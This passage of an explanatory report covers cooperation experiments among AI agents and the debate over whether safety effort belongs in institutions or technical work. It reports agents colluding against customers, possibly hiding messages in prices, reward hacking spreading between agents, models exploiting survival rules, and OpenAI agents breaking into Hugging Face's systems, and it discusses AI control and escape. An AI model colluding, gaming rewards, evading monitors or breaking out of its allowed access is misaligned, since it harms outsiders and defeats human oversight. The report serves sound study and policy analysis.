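Instructions also affect whether models cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points, so a model that defected was also following its instructions. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* notes that instructions or training that encourage kindness can help, but only when users and developers choose to use them.

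Some models fail to help even when they are told to and lose nothing by helping. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, gave ten copies of a model 20 rounds to complete tasks that required information held by other copies. Agents could share information without penalty and without losing it themselves. The researchers told every agent to maximise the group's total revenue. OpenAI's o3 completed only 17 per cent as many tasks as perfect play would have, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50 per cent and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 79 per cent.

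To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When a program answered every request, groups of o3 agents reached 95 per cent of the maximum, so o3 could do the task. When a program made all the requests and o3 only had to answer them, the groups reached 15 per cent. In its written reasoning, o3 often treated information as something to trade, although the game had no market. A small bonus for sharing, worth a tenth of a task, nearly tripled o3's output, to about half the maximum.

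Across the eight models, general ability hardly predicted performance, with a correlation of 0.16. But eight models are too few to rule out a strong link between ability and cooperation in either direction, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8.

Newer models differ from each other even when they are free to choose. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) put three of them in a simulated economy. A model earns credits through tasks, pays 10 credits a round for upkeep and shuts down if its balance falls below zero. Each model chose between options that gave different amounts to itself and to another model. Perrault and Wilder told the models there was no correct answer.

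Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 valued other models' credits as much as its own, and would let itself shut down to keep another model running. It behaved much the same when told that future partners would see its choices. It was less protective of partners that spent their spare credits on video games. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol valued a partner's credits as much as its own only if the partner was a continuation or copy of itself, or had similar goals, and it became more generous when its choices were public. GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, behaved much like Sol.

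All three are highly capable, so their differences are probably due more to training than to capability. But Perrault and Wilder warn that current models do not have a very stable disposition in such games. When they told the models that this was a repeated evaluation and that the score was the average number of credits earned, Sol and GLM became much less cooperative.

### Mediators, contracts and reputations

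If capable models defect because it earns them more, a rule that makes cooperation more rewarding should change what they do. Tewolde and colleagues tested this with five models, running one of them both with and without reasoning. The models played the prisoner's dilemma and three other games. In a public goods game, three players decide whether to contribute to a shared pot. In a trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price and whoever names the lower one earns a bonus, so each wants to undercut the other.

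The researchers added one of four mechanisms to each game:

- With repetition, the same players met again with a probability of 80 per cent after each round and could see the last three rounds.
- With reputation, players changed partners every round but could see a new partner's record.
- With mediation, players could let a neutral program choose for them, according to a plan that everyone knew in advance.
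- With contracts, players could agree on payments to each other that depended on what each of them did.

A mediator can solve the prisoner's dilemma by cooperating for both players if both use it, and defecting for a player who uses it alone. With the payoffs from the outbreak example, if the other player uses the mediator, a player gets 2 by using it too and only 1 by defecting. If the other player doesn't use it, using the mediator gives the same payoff as defecting, so a player never does worse by using it than by defecting.

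A contract can require a lone defector to give the other player 2. Cooperating is then always better, because it yields 2 whatever the other player does, while defecting yields 1 against either a cooperator (3 − 2) or another defector. In the experiments, the models themselves wrote the mediators' plans and the contracts, and voted on which to use.

The table gives the average payoff on a scale from 0 per cent, where everyone defects, to 100 per cent, where everyone cooperates. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common.

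| Mechanism | Share of the possible gain | After more successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including past partners' records | 23% | not measured |
| Reputation, own record only | 32% | not measured |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

In theory, each mechanism can sustain full cooperation among rational players, although repetition and reputation can do so only if the chance of another round is high enough. Universal defection is also an equilibrium under each mechanism, so the differences in the table come from how well the models reached and maintained cooperation.

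Reputation worked worst. Models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record, and adding information about partners' past partners reduced cooperation further. Reputation could be even less effective outside the laboratory because, as Törnberg points out, AI agents can be copied, replaced or run under changing identities.

More capable models got more out of the rules. Under mediation, GPT-4o earned 24 per cent of the possible gain, while Google's Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning, earned 87 per cent. GPT-4o often failed to use even a well-designed mediator. The results for people were similar, in that high scorers cooperated more only when the game was likely to continue. In these experiments, greater ability did little to increase cooperation unless a rule rewarded cooperating, and weaker players could not make full use of a good rule.

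Agents that cooperate may still share the gains unequally. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) reports that, under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114 per cent of what full cooperation would have given it, because other agents paid it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned only 56 per cent. The paper also reports that AI agents perform poorly when they negotiate contracts in asymmetric settings.

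### When contracts get in the way

Contracts led to worse results than having no contracts in a more realistic market. Ng and Shen had 18 copies of the model DeepSeek-V3 trade for 200 rounds. Each copy could make one of three goods and needed the other two, and it could cheat by taking a partner's goods without sending its own. They also added programs that always cheated, whose number rose from 4 at the start to 16 at the end.

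With no mechanism except conversation and memory, honest agents earned an average of 1,209 points. They earned 1,556 with a mediator, 1,130 with contracts, 852 with a court that heard complaints for a fee, and 685 when agents could pay to punish each other. Contracts slowed trade because one agent had to propose each contract and the other had to sign it. Agents completed 2,717 trades under contracts and 12,563 without them, and they broke about a fifth of the contracts that came due.

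Paying to punish cheats worked badly because each agent preferred to let others pay. Many people in Boston would pay to punish cheats, which helps explain why fines worked there. Ng and Shen ran each version only once and with one model, so the ranking of contracts against no mechanism could be due to chance. The mediator had a much larger lead and also held up against AI saboteurs. The most effective saboteurs spread rumours that nobody could check, such as claims that a partner was keeping its best deals for someone else. They reduced honest agents' earnings by 13 per cent, but trade never collapsed.

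### Five rules and seven models

In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, Chen (2026) varied both the rules and the models. Three copies of a model share 12 units of wealth unequally and have up to three rounds to pay a target amount into a common fund. If the fund is still short after the last round, every remaining agent dies, where death stands for something like being shut down. One of five rules decides what happens when the fund is short after an earlier round. Chen tried every rule with seven models and 228 combinations of starting wealth and target, for a total of 33,924 games. The table gives the average percentage of agents that died for four of the seven models.

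| If the fund is short | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4.1 nano | Range across all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody dies until the end | 41 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 41 points |
| A random agent dies | 16 | 40 | 21 | 9 | 31 points |
| The agents vote on who dies | 18 | 76 | 47 | 8 | 68 points |
| The poorest dies | 48 | 71 | 46 | 15 | 56 points |
| The richest dies | 9 | 37 | 58 | 22 | 49 points |
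| **Range across rules** | **39 points** | **53 points** | **58 points** | **22 points** | |

Chen stresses that changing only the rule moved the death rate by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. But in the same data, changing only the model moved it by 31 to 68 points, depending on the rule. So the experiment does not show that rules matter more than agents.

Ranges exaggerate extremes and tend to grow with the number of cases, which matters here because there were more models than rules. A fairer method divides the variation among all 35 averages into its sources. Differences between models account for about 38 per cent of it and differences between rules for 27 per cent. The remaining 34 per cent arises because a rule that suits one model may work badly for another. These shares depend on which rules and models Chen chose.

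No rule was safest for every model, because each one gives agents a different way to avoid paying:

- If nobody dies until the end, an agent can wait for the others to pay. Five models hardly ever let this kill them, but groups of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 often did.
- If a random agent dies, paying does not make the payer any safer, so an agent may prefer to keep its wealth and take its chances.
- If the agents vote, they can save their wealth and bargain over whom to remove. In the games that GPT-5.1 lost, its first-round payments came to only 5 per cent of the target.
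- If the poorest dies, the others can wait for that death and pay afterwards. With wealth of 1, 5 and 6 and a target of 10, the two richer agents can still reach the target by themselves.
- If the richest dies, the richest agent can save everyone by paying the whole shortfall, if it has enough. Gemini 3 Pro groups did well under this rule. In other groups, agents paid just enough to make somebody else the richest, and the group lost the dead agent's wealth.

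For all seven models, the rule that killed the poorest was not clearly the safest in any of the 228 situations. Under this rule, a poorest agent died in 30 to 87 per cent of the games, depending on the model.

A single sentence in the rules could cause much of the harm. In one-round games, GPT-5.1 groups let the poorest die 81 per cent of the time when the instructions said that the poorest would bear the loss. When Chen removed that sentence but kept the rule itself, the figure fell to 22 per cent. In three-round games without the sentence, it was 65 per cent, because agents could work out the rule from the first death.

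Stronger models did not do better overall. On average across the five rules, 11 per cent of GPT-4.1 nano agents died, compared with 14 per cent of the larger GPT-4.1 mini agents and 49 per cent of GPT-5.1 agents. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than the older Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Gemini 3 Pro did slightly worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Seven models are too few to establish a general trend, but these results do not support the idea that more capable agents will solve such problems unaided. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues on theoretical grounds that cooperation depends on how agents adapt to each other, so developers should not expect it to improve automatically as models get better at tasks.

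The game is much simpler than any real institution. Its agents cannot talk to each other, change the rule or appeal to anyone outside. The standard instructions told them to survive and become the richest. When Chen replaced this with a cooperative goal, the share of games in which GPT-5.1 groups let the poorest die fell from 87 to 68 per cent. Most of the seven models were small, and all were well behind the best models by late 2026. Chen advises developers to test a rule with the model they plan to use, and to test it again whenever either changes.

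### What a contract cannot cover

Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* that better rules often cannot close the remaining gap among purely selfish agents, because contracts cannot provide for every situation. In their example, two companies' AI agents build software together. A contract can require each agent to contribute something, but an outsider may be unable to tell how hard it tried.

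Suppose each company gets 4 if both agents work hard and 3 if both do the minimum. If only one works hard, its company gets 2 and the other company gets 5. This is another prisoner's dilemma, and the contract cannot forbid doing the minimum because nobody could prove it in court. Two selfish agents will therefore both do the minimum, and each company will get 3.

Huang and colleagues describe a prosocial agent as one that maximises

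*V* = *u* + λ*W*,

where *u* is its own payoff, *W* is the total for everyone, including itself, and λ is the weight it gives to that total. In this example, working hard lowers the agent's own payoff by 1 but raises the total by 1, so the agent works hard once λ is at least 1. Since *W* includes its own payoff, an agent with λ = 1 cares half as much about its partner as about itself. If both agents are like this, they get 4 each, so even modest concern for others can achieve what the contract could not.

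The general theorem concerns situations that a contract treats alike even though they call for different actions. For example, a contract may set a fixed delivery date when in some months it would be better to spend another week testing. If the contract fails to make the best action worthwhile for selfish agents in some of these situations, they will do worse on average than they could have. The theorem comes close to assuming its conclusion, since it applies only to contracts that fail in this way, and it does not hold where a contract can cover everything that matters. Its practical importance depends on how often contracts fall short, and experience with builders and insurers suggests that they often do.

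Huang and colleagues also tested prosocial agents in simulations, including one in which a community shares a resource it can exhaust. Prosocial groups earned more and survived more often than selfish ones under every type of contract. This counts against Hanson's recommendation to rely on law alone. But prosocial agents need institutions too. In the software example, a prosocial agent that works hard for a selfish partner gets 2 while the partner gets 5. Huang and colleagues therefore want ways to certify that an agent is cooperative, so others can check before they deal with it.

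### Cooperation against everyone else

Cooperation can harm outsiders. Suppose two firms sell the same product, production is free, and the price is 12 minus their combined output. If they compete, each makes 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16. If they agree to make only 3 each, the price rises to 6 and each earns 18. Either could cheat by making 4.5 units, which would earn it 20.25 and leave its partner with 13.5. The firms therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, and their customers pay less if the firms fail to cooperate.

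*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier simulations in which AI agents divided up products among themselves or reduced competition without being told to collude. Each agent was pursuing the goal its owner had set, so testing the agents one at a time might not have revealed the problem.

In a companion study, Marcantonio Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared ways of preventing collusion. With no special rules, severe collusion occurred in half the runs. A written ban in the agents' instructions made no reliable difference. Severe collusion fell to about 6 per cent of runs when the researchers published a list of penalties and had one program watch the market for it and another apply the penalties. As with the legal codes that donors took to poor countries, writing the rule down was not enough. Enforcement may be harder outside the experiment. Pierucci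 and colleagues warn that agents could hide messages to each other in prices or product descriptions.

The AI agents in OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation also cooperated well, but on aims nobody had authorised. A habit can spread through such a group even if most members would behave well alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, reports evidence that reward hacking (getting credit for a task by cheating instead of doing it as intended) can spread among AI agents.

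How far a habit such as cheating spreads depends partly on how many others each agent deals with. Suppose each honest neighbour of a cheat has a 40 per cent chance of copying it. If each cheat had three honest neighbours, it would convert more than one of them on average (3 × 0.4 = 1.2), and cheating could keep spreading. With only two, it would convert fewer than one (2 × 0.4 = 0.8), and cheating would tend to die out.

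This kind of copying would be a problem for schemes like Brin's, in which AIs watch one another, because an AI that watches a cheat may learn to cheat. Good behaviour can spread too. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that a single aligned agent could make others more cooperative just by talking to them. Designers can also limit what agents copy from each other. For AI systems that review scientific work, Törnberg suggests choosing reviewers that run on different models and recording each one's judgement before it sees the others'.

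## Should extra effort go into institutions or into technical work?

In Chen's games, the rule and the model both affected how many agents died. A donor or researcher who accepts that both matter still has to decide which to work on next. The choice depends on how much difference more work on each would make, which can be small even for something very important.

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who later co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate jobs, would put the extra work into institutions. He expects AI systems to go from being tools to running much of the world, and thinks that holding them back may only delay this. He contrasts three ways of seeing the danger:

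- As a race, the outcome depends on whether safety research or capability reaches the finish first. Barnett objects that there is no single finishing line and that the two affect each other.
- As a coup, the danger is that AIs with the wrong values seize power from humans. Barnett thinks this puts too much weight on values and too little on law and culture. He also expects conflicts in which humans and AIs fight side by side against other humans and AIs.
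- As a problem of poor institutions, which is Barnett's own view, the task is to have laws that are predictable enough to plan by, flexible enough to survive rapid change, and fair enough that AIs gain little by rebelling.

Barnett still thinks alignment matters, but expects the amount of alignment work to depend mainly on whether companies have a reason to pay for it.

In an online discussion of these ideas, one critic imagined an AI that escapes from OpenAI's servers and allies itself with North Korea. The critic saw this as a technical failure, because a company that could control its AI would have prevented it. Barnett thought it looked more like an ordinary conflict between groups with different aims, which institutions normally keep peaceful.

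Barnett and the critic differed less about the size of the danger than this suggests. The critic gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that, before people become obsolete, AIs will be seriously misaligned, will scheme to achieve long-run goals, and will present a united front, at least within one company. Reading these conditions strictly, Barnett put their chances at 5, 65 and 15 per cent. These multiply to about 0.5 per cent, but he put the chance of all three together at about 3 per cent, which makes sense if AIs with one of these traits are more likely to have the others. On a looser reading, he got 20 per cent. The critic concluded that they disagreed more about the value of working on other problems.

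### A task without an end

Casper's 2025 essay objects to the idea that humanity will either succeed or fail at one decisive moment. If people survive the arrival of very powerful AI, either one group will monopolise it or it will spread. Casper thinks it will probably spread, and points out that nuclear weapons did not let any country take over the world in the 1940s. (The American monopoly lasted only four years and the stockpile was small, so this is weak evidence about a larger lead.)

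Once AI has spread, some developers will almost certainly be reckless or malicious. Alignment methods will then be enough only if the people in charge of AI are reliably responsible and interactions between many systems cause no disaster. Better alignment may even do harm by making AI more useful to criminals and bringing powerful systems sooner. Casper therefore wants safety researchers to prioritise strengthening governments' ability to regulate, making developers more open and accountable, and preparing for disasters.

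### Defences outside the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also doubt that aligned models can be the main defence. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they give the example of a criminal who asks an AI to write a persuasive email. The AI cannot tell whether the email is for marketing or theft, because only the criminal knows the rest of the plan. Email filters, safer browsers and trained staff can stop the attack no matter who wrote the message. They would also help if a misaligned AI tried the same attack on its own.

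Like Wildavsky, they call this approach resilience, and they divide it into four kinds of policy:

- protecting society in general, for example by supporting a free press
- building the capacity to respond, for example by hiring technical experts into government
- preparing for particular dangers, with early warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers
- spreading AI and its oversight widely, through open models and several competing regulators

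The first three should help however AI develops. Spreading AI widely could backfire if someone builds a superintelligence, because more people could then misuse it or lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor would still spread AI widely, but cautiously, and would be ready to change course. They reject nonproliferation, meaning attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because a single leak or a cheaper training method could defeat it.

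The journalist Derek Thompson accepted much of Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument, but in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) he revisited whether AI is normal and concluded that its dangers are not. Narayanan and Kapoor took this as support for extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from releasing dangerous products. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recall that the US government once tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it, and that encryption later made online banking possible. They also argue that restrictions on AI would gain only a few months before rivals caught up.

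In the same reply, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that resilience requires legislators, agencies, hospitals and many others to act together, and that the US government is not good at organising this. A ban on a few companies looks attractive partly because one president can order it. So resilience, the policy they prefer, depends on institutions that they think work badly.

### What changed in 2026

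After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admitted in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also said they had paid too little attention to accidents during pre-release testing and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

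They now want laws that make AI companies liable for what their agents do and standards for how those companies organise their safety work. They also want more research on AI control, which means monitoring and restricting agents so they cannot do much harm even if their aims are wrong. They think extra money would achieve more in control than in alignment. Control is technical work, so two of the best-known advocates of institutional defences now recommend more spending on a technical defence as well.

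Two months later, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) called resilience the most neglected defence and wrote that existing institutions need serious reform. They still expect organisations to adopt AI much more slowly than its capabilities improve.

In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework behind that expectation holds unless there is some discontinuity, for instance from AI that improves itself. He also thought AI was nowhere near making the surprising connections behind great human discoveries. A LessWrong analysis from December 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. This is strong evidence against his doubts about creativity, at least in mathematics. But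 Narayanan had predicted fast progress on tasks with checkable answers, and a computer can check a proof. Kapoor and colleagues describe a test of open-ended AI research in which expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if that essay's forecast is wrong, hospitals would still be better off with secure computers. The forecast matters more for policies such as releasing open models, which could help in one future and be disastrous in another.

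### Why rules need technical work

One of Casper's critics, an alignment researcher, thought the essay presented two necessary jobs as alternatives. Some laboratories still study dangerous viruses without the strictest containment, but that is no reason to stop inventing better containment. Some people can invent it and make it cheap while others campaign for laboratories to use it.

Casper answered that alignment methods should exist, but that leading companies give them too much attention. Casper also thought it more likely than not that present methods were already good enough. The Hugging Face intrusion is evidence against this, though Kapoor and Narayanan say that known control methods would have prevented it.

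A different objection to Barnett's view was that improving institutions is extremely hard, because game theory and contract theory give only limited guidance and AI leaves little time for experiments or room for failed ones. The objector thought this view led back to the familiar advice to pause AI and use the time to find a safe way forward. Testing rules on AI agents first might help, although a rule that worked with one model in Chen's games often failed with another.

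Rules also need someone who can tell whether people are keeping them. Anthropic (2026) describes this problem with its own safety policy, which required stronger safeguards once a model could help make biological weapons. Its models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials might have settled the question, but they took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended. Better tests would have made this rule more useful, whatever the company's motives.

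Technical progress can also make an existing rule strong enough to work. If a safeguard costs a company 10 and the expected fine for leaving it out is 6, the company will leave it out. If researchers bring the cost down to 5, the same fine is enough to make the company use it. Substitutes for CFCs helped the Montreal Protocol in the same way. Aligned AI could make institutional problems easier still, although Powell's model is a reason to doubt that it would remove them.

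### Comparing the next pound

Funders often compare causes by their importance (how much good success would do), neglect (how little others spend on them) and tractability (how far extra money improves the chance of success). One simple way to combine these is

gain = *S* × *t* × log₂(1 + *m*/*F*),

where *S* is how much success would lower the risk of catastrophe, *t* is how much each doubling of total spending adds to the chance of success, *F* is what others already spend, and *m* is the extra money. The logarithm means that each additional pound achieves less than the one before.

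Suppose a donor has £100 million. Others already spend £1 billion on technical work, which would lower the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points if it succeeded. Each doubling of spending adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success. Giving the £100 million to technical work would then lower the risk by 0.02 × 0.1 × log₂(1.1), or about 275 in a million.

Suppose also that others spend £500 million on institutional reform, which would lower the risk by 4 percentage points if it succeeded. In this example, reform is therefore twice as important as technical work and receives half as much money. The figures are invented, and the result depends on how tractable reform is.

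| Chance of reform added by each doubling of spending | Risk reduction from reform | Risk reduction from technical work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 105 in a million | 275 in a million |
| 3 percentage points | 316 in a million | 275 in a million |
| 10 percentage points | 1,052 in a million | 275 in a million |

The ranking of institutional and technical work flips at about 2.6 percentage points. Nobody can estimate the chance of a major reform that precisely, so two careful people could easily reach opposite rankings.

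The ranking can flip again if reform depends on technical work. Suppose a new law would help only if inspectors had a reliable way to test AI systems, and there is a 25 per cent chance that they will. The bottom figure for reform then falls from 1,052 to 263, slightly below the figure for technical work. Research on testing would be worth more than the table shows, because it would also raise the value of the law.

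There is little evidence on whether institutional work is more neglected than technical safety research. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* says that for every dollar spent on making AI more capable, only a tiny fraction goes to the institutions and skills society needs to use it safely. This compares institutions with capability, so it does not show that institutional work gets less money than technical safety research. Casper's critic guessed that 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, directs about equal numbers of people to governance and technical alignment.

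Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such calculations altogether. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier ones, but there is no similar record for AI catastrophes, and people's guesses often differ by a factor of ten or more. They prefer policies that help under many different assumptions. This is sensible when such policies exist, but a funder with a fixed budget still has to choose between them. Narayanan and Kapoor make a rough comparison of the same kind when they say extra money would do more for control than for alignment.

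The answer also depends on a person's existing skills. An experienced diplomat would probably waste a year trying to learn machine learning, and many good programmers would be poor lobbyists.

### A promise to pause

Reform is tractable only if the rules it produces hold when they become hard to follow. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, is one test. In it, the company said it would stop developing or deploying more capable models if it could not first put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026.

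Anthropic gives three reasons for easing its safety restrictions: it found its danger thresholds too ambiguous to persuade others to act, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the safeguards it would eventually need were very hard for one company to achieve. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

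This is the reasoning of the prisoner's dilemma. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund agree with Anthropic that it faces a collective action problem. They note that the old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because that would trigger costly safeguards or even a pause. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. The second version of the policy let it relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones.

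Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It had found their cost reasonable. It withdrew promises about future measures that might have let competitors overtake it. This fits Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's warning about treaties that require little of their members.

The policy still had some influence. Eleven other companies adopted similar frameworks, and these helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union that require leading developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. A company cannot withdraw from these laws as it can from its own promise to pause, but they let developers decide much of what their frameworks contain.

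In place of the pause, Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals. It calls the goals nonbinding and grades its own progress. Williams and Freund object that outsiders review the reports only in narrow circumstances. On balance, though, they prefer an honest statement of what the company will do to a promise it would not keep. They add that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

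Anthropic has since issued three more versions of the policy, all by the end of May. In November, the company said in a filing for its public share sale that, based on the progress it expects, it had met the policy's threshold for AI that greatly speeds up research. Under the February version, crossing that threshold commits the company to pursue its own published goals but does not require it to stop.

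### Does a bad reputation cost anything?

Many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by Zvi Mowshowitz. In theory, customers, staff and investors can enforce a company's promises by refusing to deal with it once they no longer trust it.

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The coalition accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of quietly weakening its safety pledges. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories include MIRI's Nate Soares and Oliver Hart, who won a Nobel prize for work on contracts. Another signatory, Guillaume Verdon, wants AI to advance faster, and Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, identifies him with the e/acc movement.

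The share sale raised more than $81 billion, the most in history, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The newsletter's publisher, the Center for AI Safety, led the statement, which more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. Investors evidently did not punish the company much, although the statement came out the day before the sale and had little time to influence them. The statement may matter more to people deciding where to work. The signatories also disagree about what should happen to AI, so, unlike the buyers in Hadfield and Weingast's model, they would find it hard to agree on what Anthropic must do to regain their trust.

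### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Company rules can also constrain employees more than the company. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns or speaking out.

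The researchers reject this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with the evaluator METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared what the company had told staff about the dismissals would discourage open disagreement.

Outsiders cannot settle who is right, because OpenAI controls most of the evidence. A company may have good reason to protect secrets, including some that would help attackers. But if it alone decides what its staff may tell an evaluator, the evaluator's access depends on the company it is supposed to check. A law could specify what researchers may report and to whom, and let an independent body hear disputes.

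Courts may provide another check. Hiscott and Hendrycks report new lawsuits against AI companies for losing control of their systems. If the companies lose, using safeguards will cost them less than going without, which is what Kapoor and Narayanan hope liability will achieve.

### Bills before Congress

A national law could solve part of Anthropic's problem by also applying to its American competitors. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news site Transformer in early December 2026, describes three major proposals in the US Congress. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could have models evaluated and block dangerous ones. Stronger state laws would stay in force.

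| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators work inside companies, developers are liable for unintended harm to third parties, and the government can limit how fast capabilities grow |

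None of them had become law by 4 December, so it is not yet known whether such rules would bind. The process is also slow. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. Even if Congress had passed it in December 2026, they would not have applied until mid-2028, after the date by which Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace a company's research staff.

A more drastic bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, which also has not passed, would ban superintelligent AI and pause development of advanced AI. The variety of proposals suggests that more politicians now take the danger seriously, but opponents gain time while supporters argue about which bill to back.

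### The Manchester Compact

American law would not bind a laboratory in China, so competition between countries would remain. On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants to use the position to negotiate a "Manchester Compact", which Burnham's office says would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

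The G20 includes the United States and China, so an agreement there could cover most leading developers. But according to Business Quarter, Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, even though a parliamentary committee called for one in September. If other governments also wait, they may all sign a statement that none of them has to enforce at home.

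Unlike a limit on missiles, a promise to keep humans in control would be hard to check, because a government would need to know what AI systems were doing inside another country's companies and armed forces. Disclosure and independent checks could provide some of that knowledge, but only if inspectors had access and tests that could tell a controlled system from one that merely behaved well while they watched.
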